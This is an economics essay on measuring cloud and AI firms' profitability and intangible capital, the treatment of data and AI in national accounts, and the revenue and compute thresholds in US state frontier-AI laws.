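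AWS's published profit of $40 billion and return of 26 percent imply total assets of roughly $154 billion in 2024. At a return of 14 percent, the same profit would require about $286 billion of capital, so about $132 billion would have to be missing from AWS's accounts. Whether its past research could be worth that much depends on how quickly research loses its value.

### Asset lives, old data centres and AI spending

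Microsoft and AWS had both extended the useful lives of their servers, which lowers yearly depreciation and raises reported profit. Microsoft argued that the CMA was therefore mistaking a change in accounting estimates for market power. A similar change improved Google's 2022 cloud operating margin from −11 to −7 percent when the company restated its results to assume that servers last six years instead of four, with a smaller change for network equipment.

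The CMA answered that a longer server life also leaves more capital on the balance sheet, which pushes the return back down. It tested AWS's changes in the years they took effect and found that the return was still above the cost of capital. This answer is convincing because the gap was so wide, although extending server lives could matter more for a company earning a 15 percent return.

Microsoft also complained that the CMA had ignored much of the cost of building Azure. Many of the early data-centre assets had reached the end of their useful lives before 2018 and no longer appeared in the accounts. The CMA replied that these assets had earned their returns before 2018, and that it had left out those returns as well. Microsoft had not claimed that it was still using the assets.

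That is a fair way to measure the return in a given year, but it doesn't show whether investors were overpaid for the whole venture. If a business loses money for ten years and then earns a 25 percent return, some of the later profit makes up for the early losses and the risk that the profit would never come. Counting only the profitable years understates how hard it was to succeed.

AWS (2025) objected more broadly in its response to the provisional decision, arguing that high profits are normal when companies compete through uncertain innovation and that its returns were in the middle of the range for cloud companies. It had also cut prices at least 151 times since 2006. Zúñiga similarly argued in *International Center for Law and Economics response to provisional decision* that high profitability does not mean competition is absent.

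Price cuts alone are weak evidence because the cost of computing has fallen for decades, and a company with market power can pass on part of the saving and keep the rest. The point about innovation is stronger, because investors fund risky projects in the hope of large profits from the few that succeed. An authority that compares only the winners' returns with an average cost of capital will therefore find excess profit in almost any innovative industry, so it matters how long the profits last. AWS had earned more than its cost of capital every year since 2015, which was long enough for some very rich competitors to respond.

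Microsoft said that heavy spending on AI chips showed the market had not settled down. The CMA found that AI was probably lowering Microsoft's returns, because its AI services had different margins from the rest of Azure and needed rapidly growing investment.

The same spending makes later returns harder to interpret. A cloud company that doubles its stock of chips records the capital straight away, but the revenue may take years to arrive. Its return could fall towards 14 percent even as it buys up capacity that its competitors can't get.

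### What followed the decision

The CMA based its decision on the profit analysis as well as on high market shares, the cost of building data centres and the difficulty of moving between clouds. To illustrate the possible harm, it calculated that if prices were 5 percent above those in a well-functioning market, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. Microsoft had called an earlier version of this figure "purely hypothetical". That description was accurate, because the CMA did not estimate how far prices actually exceeded a competitive level.

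The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA set rules for how each company behaves. On 31 March 2026 the board decided not to prioritise those cases. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, had recused himself, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), the law firm Macfarlanes called the board's decision a surprise.

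Microsoft and Amazon announced changes to the fees for moving data out of their clouds and to how their services work with other services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed giving the company that status in October. The CMA said in October that more could be done to improve choice in cloud services, and in November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two technical tools, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

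### Fisher and McGowan's objection

Economists debated this use of accounts long before cloud computing. *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits*, published by Franklin Fisher and John McGowan in 1983, argued that an outsider can learn almost nothing from an accounting return about whether a company earns monopoly profits. Fisher had testified for IBM in an American monopoly case.

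An investment's economic return is the discount rate at which its future cash is worth what the investment cost. The accounting return in a given year also depends on when the cash arrives, how the company depreciates the asset and how fast the company is growing. Fisher and McGowan constructed hypothetical companies with identical economic returns and very different accounting returns. They showed that accounting returns could even rank two companies in the wrong order.

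A small example shows the same effect. Two kinds of project each cost 100, last two years and earn an economic return of exactly 10 percent. One pays nothing in the first year and 121 in the second. The other pays 88 and then 24.2. Both owners charge 50 of depreciation a year and calculate the return by dividing each year's profit by the capital at the start of that year.

| Accounting return | Company starting the same number each year | Company starting twice as many each year |
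|---|---|---|
| Projects that pay late | 14% | −12% |
| Projects that pay early | 8% | 20% |

At a 10 percent cost of capital, a regulator would find excess profit in two of the four cases, when it should find none. It would also conclude that late-paying projects are better for a steady company and worse for a growing one.

William Long and David Ravenscraft replied in 1984 that such examples were unrepresentative and that accounting returns still contained useful information about real companies. Fisher and McGowan had shown that large errors were possible, but not that they were common.

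The British economist John Kay had offered a more constructive answer in 1976, when he proved that a project's economic return can be calculated from its accounting returns over its whole life, whatever depreciation method the company uses. The late-paying project above loses 50 on capital of 100 in its first year, then earns 71 on capital of 50, so its accounting returns are −50 and 142 percent. Their average, weighted by each year's opening capital discounted at 10 percent, is exactly 10 percent, the project's economic return.

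A regulator rarely sees a business over its whole life. In *The Economic Analysis of Accounting Profitability* (1987), Jeremy Edwards, Kay and Colin Mayer showed that accounts for a shorter period can still be informative if assets have economically sensible values at its beginning and end, usually based on replacement cost. The CMA cites the book to support its method. But this argument depends on valuing the assets properly, which is hardest for the intangibles that accountants leave out.

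The reply therefore applies much better to AWS's servers than to a trained model. It also explains why the CMA was right to look at ten years and several measures of capital, since the timing of cash or depreciation is less likely to explain a wide and persistent gap.

### Why growth can reverse the bias

Leaving out intangibles does not always make a company look too profitable. Let *T* be its recorded capital, *K* its unrecorded capital, *r* its true return on both and *g* the yearly growth rate of the unrecorded capital. True profit is *r*(*T* + *K*). Expensing reduces this by *gK*, the amount by which new spending exceeds amortisation. Dividing by recorded capital gives:

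recorded return = *r* + (*r* − *g*) × *K*/*T*

The accounts overstate a company's return if its unrecorded capital grows at a lower rate than its true return, and understate it if that capital grows faster. Suppose an AI developer has 100 of recorded capital and 150 of unrecorded models, earns a true return of 20 percent and increases its stock of models by 60 percent a year. Its true profit is 50, but its accounts show a loss of 40 and a return of −40 percent.

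A mature software company and a young model developer can therefore have equally large unrecorded assets, yet the mature company can report a return above its cost of capital while the developer reports one below. The test would tend to flag only the mature company, regardless of which had more power over its customers. If the developer's spending later levelled off, its reported return could jump without any price increase.

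The CMA did not calculate a return for Google, partly because Google's cloud business had lost money until 2023. Its margin rose from −74 percent in 2018 to 14 percent by 2024. While it was losing money, Google was building the third-largest cloud business in the UK, with funding from its parent company that few newcomers could match.

### The dispute over rising markups

Economists have used company accounts to ask whether market power has increased across the whole economy. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, estimated markups, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, for listed American companies. On average, prices were 21 percent above that cost in 1980 and 61 percent above it by 2016. Companies that already had high markups accounted for most of the increase.

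Accounts don't show the cost of one more unit, so the three economists inferred it from an input that companies can adjust quickly:

markup = output elasticity × sales / spending on the input

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1 percent more of the input. Their input was "cost of goods sold", an accounting line that covers direct production costs such as materials and factory wages. It generally excludes research, marketing and head-office staff, which companies report as overheads.

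Suppose a company has sales of 100, with 80 of direct costs and 10 of overheads. Twenty years later it still has sales of 100, but direct costs have fallen to 60 and overheads, such as software, research and marketing, have risen to 30. If an economist treats only direct costs as the adjustable input, with an elasticity of 0.85, the markup rises from 1.06 to 1.42. If the economist instead includes both kinds of cost, the total is 90 in both years and the markup doesn't change.

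James Traina made this criticism in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018). When he included overheads in costs, most of the increase in markups disappeared. De Loecker and his co-authors replied that overheads do not belong in the cost of one more unit, because a company does not need to hire another lawyer to sell another box. They also found that average profit, after overheads and the cost of recorded capital, had risen from about 1 percent of sales to 8 percent, so higher overheads could not account for the whole increase in markups.

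Neither side's classification fits every company. Some sales staff costs vary with output, while much research and marketing spending is investment in future years. If spending is investment, an economist has to remove it from current costs and then charge for the use of the capital it created, which again requires an estimate of how long that capital lasts.

A high markup also doesn't necessarily mean an excess profit. An AI developer might charge $3 for answers that cost $1 to produce, a markup of 3, and still lose money after paying for training. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 roughly fits this pattern. The markup shows that the developer can charge far more than the cost of an extra answer, but any company with large fixed costs must do that to cover them.

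### Estimating intangibles from takeover prices

To correct these measures, economists usually add up a company's past research spending and subtract depreciation at an assumed rate. Many have used 15 percent a year, partly out of habit. For *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, Michael Ewens, Ryan Peters and Sean Wang looked for better evidence in the accounts that buyers prepare after a takeover.

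Ewens and his co-authors compared the amounts that buyers recorded for identifiable intangibles and goodwill with each acquired company's past spending on research and overheads. They looked for the depreciation rate, and the share of overheads to treat as investment, that best explained the prices. They adjusted goodwill for overpayment and for the benefits of combining the two businesses, and added failed companies so that the sample would not contain only those worth buying.

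By one estimate, research capital loses about a third of its value each year on average, and more than 40 percent in high-technology industries. Between a quarter and a third of overhead spending looked like long-term investment.

These rates greatly affect the measured return of the example company, which has a profit of 30 and recorded capital of 100. If it has long spent 40 a year on research that depreciates at 15 percent a year, its research is worth about 267 and its return is about 8 percent. If the research loses a third of its value each year, it is worth only 120 and the return is about 14 percent. With a 10 percent cost of capital, the company earns excess profit at the higher depreciation rate but not at the lower one.

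To keep $132 billion of intangibles from shrinking, AWS would have to spend about $44 billion a year if they lost a third of their value annually, or $20 billion at the older 15 percent rate. The CMA's figures imply that AWS's total operating costs, including electricity, depreciation and salaries, were about $68 billion in 2024 and only $33 billion in 2020. It therefore seems unlikely that AWS could have spent enough on research and marketing to build such a stock. The CMA's reasoning about AWS's research was thin, but its conclusion that AWS earned excess profits was probably right.

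The case is less clear for Microsoft's Cloud & Enterprise division. Its capital would have to be more than three times the CMA's estimate to reduce a 45 percent return to 14 percent. That is a large gap, but the division sells software that Microsoft has developed over decades, and the published figures are too incomplete to check.

Takeover buyers pay for market power as well as useful technology, so some of the "intangible capital" in these estimates may be expected monopoly profit. Ewens and his co-authors reduce the problem by using prices only to estimate general rates, which they apply to each company's actual spending. But if the acquired companies typically had market power, the rates would overstate intangible capital, and economists who used them would underestimate excess profit at other companies.

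The rates may also be a poor guide to AI. The takeovers in the study largely predate the market for large language models. A model that competitors overtake within six months loses its value much faster than a third a year, though some of the knowledge its developer gained from training may keep its value longer.

### Mismeasured profit and real market power

Critics of profit studies argue that leaving intangibles out of the accounts distorts measured profit. This is independent of the claim, made by critics of large technology companies, that owning large intangibles gives a company power over its market.

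A small software company with no power to raise prices in a crowded market might report a 30 percent return because it expensed the program it sells. Counting the program as capital could reduce that return to 10 percent. A developer might earn 8 percent on 400 of capital, most of it spent on models and data that no competitor could afford to reproduce. Correcting its accounts removes the apparent excess profit, but its customers still have no other supplier.

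*Rents and Intangible Capital* (2023), by Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly, studies why American companies have invested so little relative to their rising market values. It divides the gap into the value of unrecorded intangibles, the excess profits companies earn on physical capital, and the excess profits they earn on intangibles. Both components involving intangibles were important, particularly in fast-growing industries. So missing assets explain part of what looks like market power, but companies can also earn excess profits on those assets.

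In *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024), Maarten De Ridder describes one way this could happen. In his model, some companies are better than others at using software and similar intangibles, which cost a lot to develop but make each extra unit cheaper to produce. Those companies can undercut their competitors, and newcomers hesitate to enter because even a better product might not win against such low prices. Customers may benefit at first, but innovation later slows as fewer companies try to compete.

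To test for this kind of power, an authority needs to know what a competitor would have to build and whether customers would move to it. The CMA found that a newcomer would have to sink large amounts into data centres and servers, and that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year. AWS replied that customers often stay for good engineering reasons, and that the CMA had no benchmark for how much switching to expect in a competitive market. Recording all of AWS's research spending as an asset would not resolve that disagreement.

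## Data and AI in national statistics: the 2025 international standard

Economists who want to add missing intangibles to a company's capital have to estimate them study by study, but national statisticians already add some of them for whole economies. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates America's gross domestic product (GDP), extended its definition of investment to software in 1998 and to research and development in 2013, according to Santiago Calderón's *Toward Economics Statistics On* (2026). Both count as investment even when a company records them as expenses.

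Statisticians follow the System of National Accounts, a manual that the United Nations publishes with four other international bodies. Most countries still use the 2008 edition. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition that adds data to the list of assets.

### How an expensed cost adds to GDP

GDP adds up each company's value added, which is its output minus what it buys from other companies and uses up. Suppose a retailer has sales of $500 million, buys $200 million of goods and services, and pays its staff $250 million. Of that pay, $100 million goes to programmers who write software for the retailer's own use. The retailer expenses their pay and reports a profit of $50 million.

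Based on the retailer's accounts, its value added would be $300 million, with $250 million of pay and $50 million of profit. Statisticians instead treat the software as something the retailer produced for itself, which raises its output to $600 million and its value added to $400 million. The extra $100 million counts as investment and stays in the country's capital stock until the software wears out.

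National accounts have no equivalent of the six conditions in IAS 38. As Columbia Business School points out, GDP includes investment when a company spends the money, whether or not any return follows. A failed project therefore adds as much to GDP as a successful one that cost the same. That would be a poor rule for a single company's balance sheet, because a lender needs to know about the failure. Statisticians cover thousands of projects, so they can allow for failures in the average rate at which they write off software.

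### What counts as data

The 2008 edition counted databases as assets but not the information in them, according to Singh (2025). The 2025 edition counts both. It defines data as "information content" that someone produces by observing phenomena and recording them digitally, and that brings an economic benefit in production, according to Strassner's presentation for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The phenomena themselves are not assets. For instance, a city's digital record of traffic can be data, but a car passing a sensor isn't. Paper records don't count, according to a draft handbook from the UN Statistics Division.

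The BEA counts data as an asset only if an organisation uses it repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. By-products of other work, such as payroll records, count only if the organisation deliberately stores or organises them for another use.

AI has an "of which" line under computer software, which shows how much of the software total is AI. For example, a country might report $500 billion of software investment, of which $80 billion is AI. The line is meant for countries that find the distinction useful, so some may never publish it.

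Statisticians value data at its market price if someone sells it. But companies build most data for their own use, and Mitchell (2023) warns that many ways of valuing data conflict with the principles behind national accounts. For example, an estimate of what 23andMe's database could earn for a drug company depends on which company it is. Statisticians therefore value own-use data by adding up what it cost to produce.

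### The sum-of-costs method

The method starts with pay because governments already collect good figures on how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. The table applies the method to an invented industry, using made-up pay figures and the BEA's shares of time.

| Occupation | Total pay, $ million | Share of time producing data | Labour cost of data, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrators | 10 | 60% | 6 |
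| Data scientists | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Accountants | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Software developers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Warehouse staff | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 360 | | 33 |

The statistician then allows for other costs, such as electricity, office space and equipment. The BEA takes two industries that do similar work, data processing and computer programming, and divides their total output by their labour costs. If the ratio is 2, the $33 million of labour costs becomes $66 million of investment. The BEA adds no separate mark-up because output already includes those industries' profits.

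To turn yearly investment into a stock, the BEA assumes that data lasts five years on average and loses a third of its remaining value each year. The $66 million falls to $44 million after one year and about $29 million after two. As with estimates of companies' research capital, assuming slower depreciation would make the stock much larger.

The shares of time are the weakest part of the calculation. Santiago Calderón picked occupations likely to produce data, then used a sample of online job advertisements to find what share mentioned relevant skills. The BEA rounds the results to the nearest 5 percent, sets anything below 10 percent to zero and caps the rest at 90 percent. But the share of advertisements that mention a skill doesn't measure how much of the week people spend using it. If 60 percent of advertisements for a job mention databases, people in that job might spend 60 percent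 or 10 percent of their time on them.

### What the official estimates show

By this method, American organisations invested $875 billion in data and databases for their own use in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997. The stock of these assets was worth almost $2 trillion. Private investment in data was of the same order of magnitude as private investment in software or research.

Counting data investment raises average GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year. The increase is small because data investment was large throughout the period, so including it raises GDP in the early years as well as the late ones. Government data adds less than private data because statisticians already value government output at cost, so they add only the data's yearly depreciation.

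Santiago Calderón gives each year's estimate without a range. Since the method multiplies labour costs by one factor for the whole economy, a factor 10 percent lower would cut the 2024 figure by $87.5 billion. Since its earlier work, the BEA has also added government and removed the time people spend analysing data, which the new standard treats as using data.

Statistics Canada estimated in 2019 that the country had invested between about C$29 billion and C$40 billion in data, databases and data science in 2018, depending on how much of their time staff spent on this work. These figures include data science, so they are not comparable with the latest American ones. The agency had very little information on sales of data, so it valued everything at cost, including a return on capital. It still had to do so four years later, according to Amegble, Bugge and Sinclair (2023). It has since made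 its assumptions more precise, according to the conference abstract *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025).

The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* also estimates data investment by adding up costs. It lists several intangibles that national accounts still leave out, including brands, industrial designs, business processes and the training that employers give their staff. Brookings cites research estimating that about $800 billion of American spending on intangibles went uncounted in 2003. National accounts have closed some of that gap by counting research as investment, but they still mostly exclude a developer's knowledge of how to organise a large training run.

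### Where a training run belongs

A frontier training run can fall into several statistical categories at once.

| Category | What it might include | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The trained model | An estimate based on pay misses most of the compute |
| Research and development | Experiments, and perhaps the main training run | The same engineers also count under software |
| Data | Collecting and labelling records for repeated use | Data made for research belongs under research |
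| Purchases used up in production | Rented cloud computing | The cost adds nothing to GDP unless the model counts as an asset |

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run, with $100 million going to staff pay and $900 million to cloud computing from an American supplier. If statisticians count the model as a $1 billion investment, the developer's output rises by $1 billion. After they subtract the $900 million of computing it bought, the developer adds $100 million to GDP, and the cloud company and its suppliers contribute at most another $900 million. If statisticians treat the training run as an ordinary operating expense, the developer's purchases cancel out the cloud company's sales, and the run adds nothing to GDP.

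Even if statisticians agree that the model is an asset, they may badly misjudge its value. Multiplying the developer's $100 million of pay by 2 would value the model at $200 million, which is $800 million too low. The method works only if AI developers spend money in roughly the same proportions as ordinary programming companies, which they don't. Anthropic's personnel cost $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if every employee had worked on research, doubling that figure would give $6.3 billion, while the company reported spending $9.74 billion on research and development.

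The American figures for research suffer less from this problem because the BEA bases them on surveys of company spending (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*). A developer that reports its training as research should include the compute. The same training run could therefore add $1 billion to investment if counted as research, or $200 million if counted as software.

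Counting the same work as both data and research would be worse, so the BEA reduces the share of each occupation's time that it counts as producing data. If 40 percent of an occupation's work produces data and 20 percent of its members mainly do research, the BEA counts 40 × (1 − 0.2) = 32 percent. This assumes that researchers are as likely as their colleagues to produce data. If all the researchers' work produced data, the correct figure would be 20 percent, and if none of it did, 40 percent. The BEA makes a similar deduction for software.

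Frontier developers' spending on training data may barely appear in the $875 billion estimate. Data prepared for research belongs in the research figures, and data discarded within a year doesn't qualify as an asset. The estimate also covers only data that organisations produce themselves, so it excludes purchased datasets.

Another overlap, between chips and the models trained on them, is deliberate. When a cloud company buys chips, they count as investment, and when a developer rents them to train a model, the rent becomes part of the model's cost. GDP includes both because it is a gross measure. Net domestic product subtracts the wear on the chips, so it is a better guide to how much an economy has gained.

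Researchers who measure AI spending separately also have to decide what counts as investment. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides AI investment in the European Union into skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. This measure is broader than the one in the national accounts, which do not count employers' spending on staff training as investment.

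### How much AI the American figures miss

The BEA can't yet measure how much of American GDP comes from producing AI. Highfill and colleagues at the agency report that its detailed tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade but have no product category for AI alone. To separate AI chips and software from everything else, they suggest buying private data or using the published accounts of companies such as Nvidia. Using company accounts would reproduce some of their gaps in official statistics.

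The agency's director announced in June that the agency would publish experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). Arora said the figures would cover activities such as building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy.

Outside estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Economists at Goldman Sachs calculated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, according to Fortune (2025), but only $45 billion of that appeared in GDP, according to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. Part of the economists' argument is that GDP leaves out a chip until someone buys the finished product. That doesn't show that output is missing, because the price of a $1,500 laptop already includes its $400 chip, and counting both would overstate output by $400. The statistics do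 understate GDP if they miss the final sale or treat a long-lived asset as something a company has used up.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey estimated that AI accounted for about $250 billion of GDP in 2025. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), they combined the production of answers for customers with research and training, and adjusted for quality using the prices that developers charge other companies. By this measure, output was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year, or 27-fold.

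That figure comes mostly from falling prices. If a developer sells $100 million of answers in each of two years, but the price of an equally good answer falls by 90 percent, its revenue stays the same while its price-adjusted output rises tenfold. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to build separate accounts for AI, which seems sensible because national totals in dollars barely reflect such improvements. But the growth rate measures how much more capability people are buying. If two developers cut prices equally fast, it would be the same whether one of them had 90 percent of the market or half.

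#### Nvidia's missing exports

AI spending shows up clearly in American investment, but its effect on GDP is much smaller because most of the equipment is imported. AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth, but net imports of equipment subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this subtraction is too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign companies to make them, and sells most of them abroad to server makers. The servers then enter the United States at a price that includes Nvidia's profit. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and an American data centre buys it inside a server for $50,000.

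| $ per chip | What GDP should record | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Exports by Nvidia | +30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +30,000 | 0 |

The export is missing because the chip never crosses the American border on its way to the server maker, and no foreign company pays Nvidia for its designs. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave out Nvidia's profit too, so that profit isn't counted in any country's GDP.

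Epoch AI estimates that this has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If that estimate covered the same period as Axios's figures, adding the missing growth would roughly triple AI's contribution. Epoch AI can't observe the missing transactions either, so it uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a proxy. Its projection of a gap of almost two points by the end of 2028 assumes that this profit keeps growing exponentially.

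The BEA did not dispute the analysis. It told Epoch AI that recording goods when ownership changes is "more challenging" than recording them at the border, because customs forms don't capture these sales. It had considered such a change in 2014 but had no plans to make it, partly because of the data and partly because critics objected to counting foreign-made goods as American exports.

Nvidia's profit does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up pay, profits and taxes and in theory equals GDP. In the first quarter of 2026, gross domestic income was 0.9 percent lower than GDP, so other errors are evidently larger than this one.

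### What better totals would still leave out

Even perfect totals would measure data and models by what they cost. Santiago Calderón found the most data investment in professional services, government and finance. The information industry, which includes search engines and social networks, was in the next group. That ranking makes sense as a measure of where people spend their time recording things. Building inspectors spend 60 percent of their time this way, one of the highest shares of any occupation. But like company accounts, the method assigns little value to search logs, which take hardly any staff time to collect.

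The totals also wouldn't identify anyone. By law, Statistics Canada can't release any information it collects that could identify a person or business, according to its guidance on the *2026 Census for Collective Dwellings*. Other statistical agencies make similar promises because companies would otherwise be reluctant to answer honestly.

Companies' figures are hardest to keep confidential in a concentrated industry. Suppose one AI developer spent $11 billion on training, another spent $8 billion and the rest spent $1 billion combined. If a statistical agency published the $20 billion total, the largest developer could subtract its own spending and learn that its main competitor had spent at most $9 billion. Agencies usually withhold such a total or merge it with another industry's. The more concentrated AI training becomes, the less they can publish about it. They might still be able to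 publish the combined share of the four largest companies, as the US Census Bureau does for sales in many industries, but only if there were enough companies to hide each one's figure.

#### Models that move on paper

A multinational can assign an intangible asset to a subsidiary in another country without moving any people or machines. Suppose a developer trains a model with American staff on chips in Texas, then transfers the rights to an Irish subsidiary that licenses the model to German customers. Ireland's accounts would show the asset and the income from it. The model might still run in Texas, and the staff who could change it or switch it off would still be American.

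Such transfers can overwhelm a small country's statistics. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinationals had moved intellectual property there. Epoch AI found that annual American exports of intellectual property rose by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025. About 65 percent of the increase came from exports to places such as Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Differences in tax law could therefore mislead a government that used national capital stocks to judge which countries controlled frontier AI.

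#### Free models

Openly released weights pose almost the opposite problem, because companies can use the model in countries whose accounts record no asset. Moonshot's spending on Kimi K3 should count as investment in China. An American company that downloads the weights pays nothing, so American statisticians record neither an import nor an asset. They see only what the company spends on running the model or pays another company to run it.

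If a company replaces a closed model that costs $10 million a year with a free one that costs $2 million a year to run, measured spending on AI falls by $8 million, even if its staff get the same work done. The company's profit rises by $8 million, so GDP still includes the benefit, but AI spending figures don't show it.

For now this probably matters little for American consumers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which fewer than 6 percent of AI users use open models. But open models' share of use has recently grown a lot on services that let programmers switch between models, and customers of these services tend to use AI heavily. An account based on sales would underestimate that shift because open models are cheap.

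### When countries will adopt the standard

The United Nations wants countries to adopt the 2025 edition in 2029 or 2030. The BEA took five years to implement the previous update, according to Epoch AI, and it is now publishing experimental estimates for data to get comments on its method. Under new guidelines on international trade, sales like Nvidia's should also count as American exports, but the old objections remain.

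A task team from the IMF and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has written guidance on producing comparable estimates, according to the UN Statistics Division. The hard part will be finding out how people spend their working time. In responses published with the Division's *Recording of data in the National Accounts*, statistical offices described how they might do this. One planned to add questions to its survey of companies' technology use but doubted that the answers would cover employees outside IT who produce data. Spain's office planned to try adding a module on data, AI and the other new assets to its survey of companies' purchases and investment.

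## Revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws

National statisticians can't publish figures for individual companies, but a safety law has to specify which developers it covers. California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests: the number of computing operations used to train a model and the developer's revenue in the previous year. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later.

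Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they didn't need to measure market power. However, they used revenue, a figure from company accounts, to help identify the most important developers.

### The compute test and the revenue test

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and other further training. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer" under the law.

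A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days, and would cost about $139 million. For now, at least, the compute test alone therefore excludes most small firms. A handful of models exceed the threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will matter more as that number grows.

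Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A data-centre company could therefore own 100,000 chips and not be covered by the law.

It is harder to say whether a start-up is covered if it downloads a very large model and trains it slightly further. California's definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so it probably does not cover the start-up. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cited here leaves out that wording, so coverage under the bill is less clear.

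### What developers must do on each side of the line

| Duty or penalty in California | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
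| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face the Act's fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer does not have to publish how much compute it used, even though the law depends on that number.

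As the last row shows, the revenue threshold also affects who can be fined. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the Act's fines apply only to large developers. An employee could still sue a smaller developer for retaliation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits its main fines to large developers, up to $3 million for repeat violations. It allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

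New York's ownership rule requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, but a publicly traded developer has to name only those who own at least 50 percent. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the rule takes effect. If it had stayed private, it would have had to name Amazon and Google, which each expected to own about 14 percent. As a listed company, it doesn't have to name either in its New York statement, though its prospectus names both.

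Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois uses the same thresholds and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Unlike financial auditors, these auditors will check whether a large developer has followed the law's safety requirements. The bill lets them see unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part.

### Anthropic and last year's revenue

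Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and almost $4.6 billion in 2025. If SB 53 had taken effect a year earlier, Anthropic would have counted as a smaller developer throughout 2025, even if it had trained a model above the compute threshold.

By the middle of that year, Anthropic had taken in $1.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Over the full year, it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, and it finished with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The test would have treated one of the world's leading AI developers as small because it was based on sales from before most of the company's growth.

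Lawmakers considered two other tests that would have covered Anthropic sooner. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

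| Financial test | First year Anthropic passed the amount | When the test could first apply |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of compute costs | Probably 2023, or earlier | As soon as it spent the money |
| More than $100 million of revenue | 2024 | January 2025 |
| More than $500 million of revenue | 2025 | January 2026 |

The first row is uncertain because Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in 2023 included more than training. Still, the expense was more than four times the threshold.

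California lost little by choosing the later test, because SB 53 took effect in the same month that Anthropic's 2025 revenue began to count. Anthropic also supported the bill, and the legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A similar delay could matter more with a less cooperative developer.

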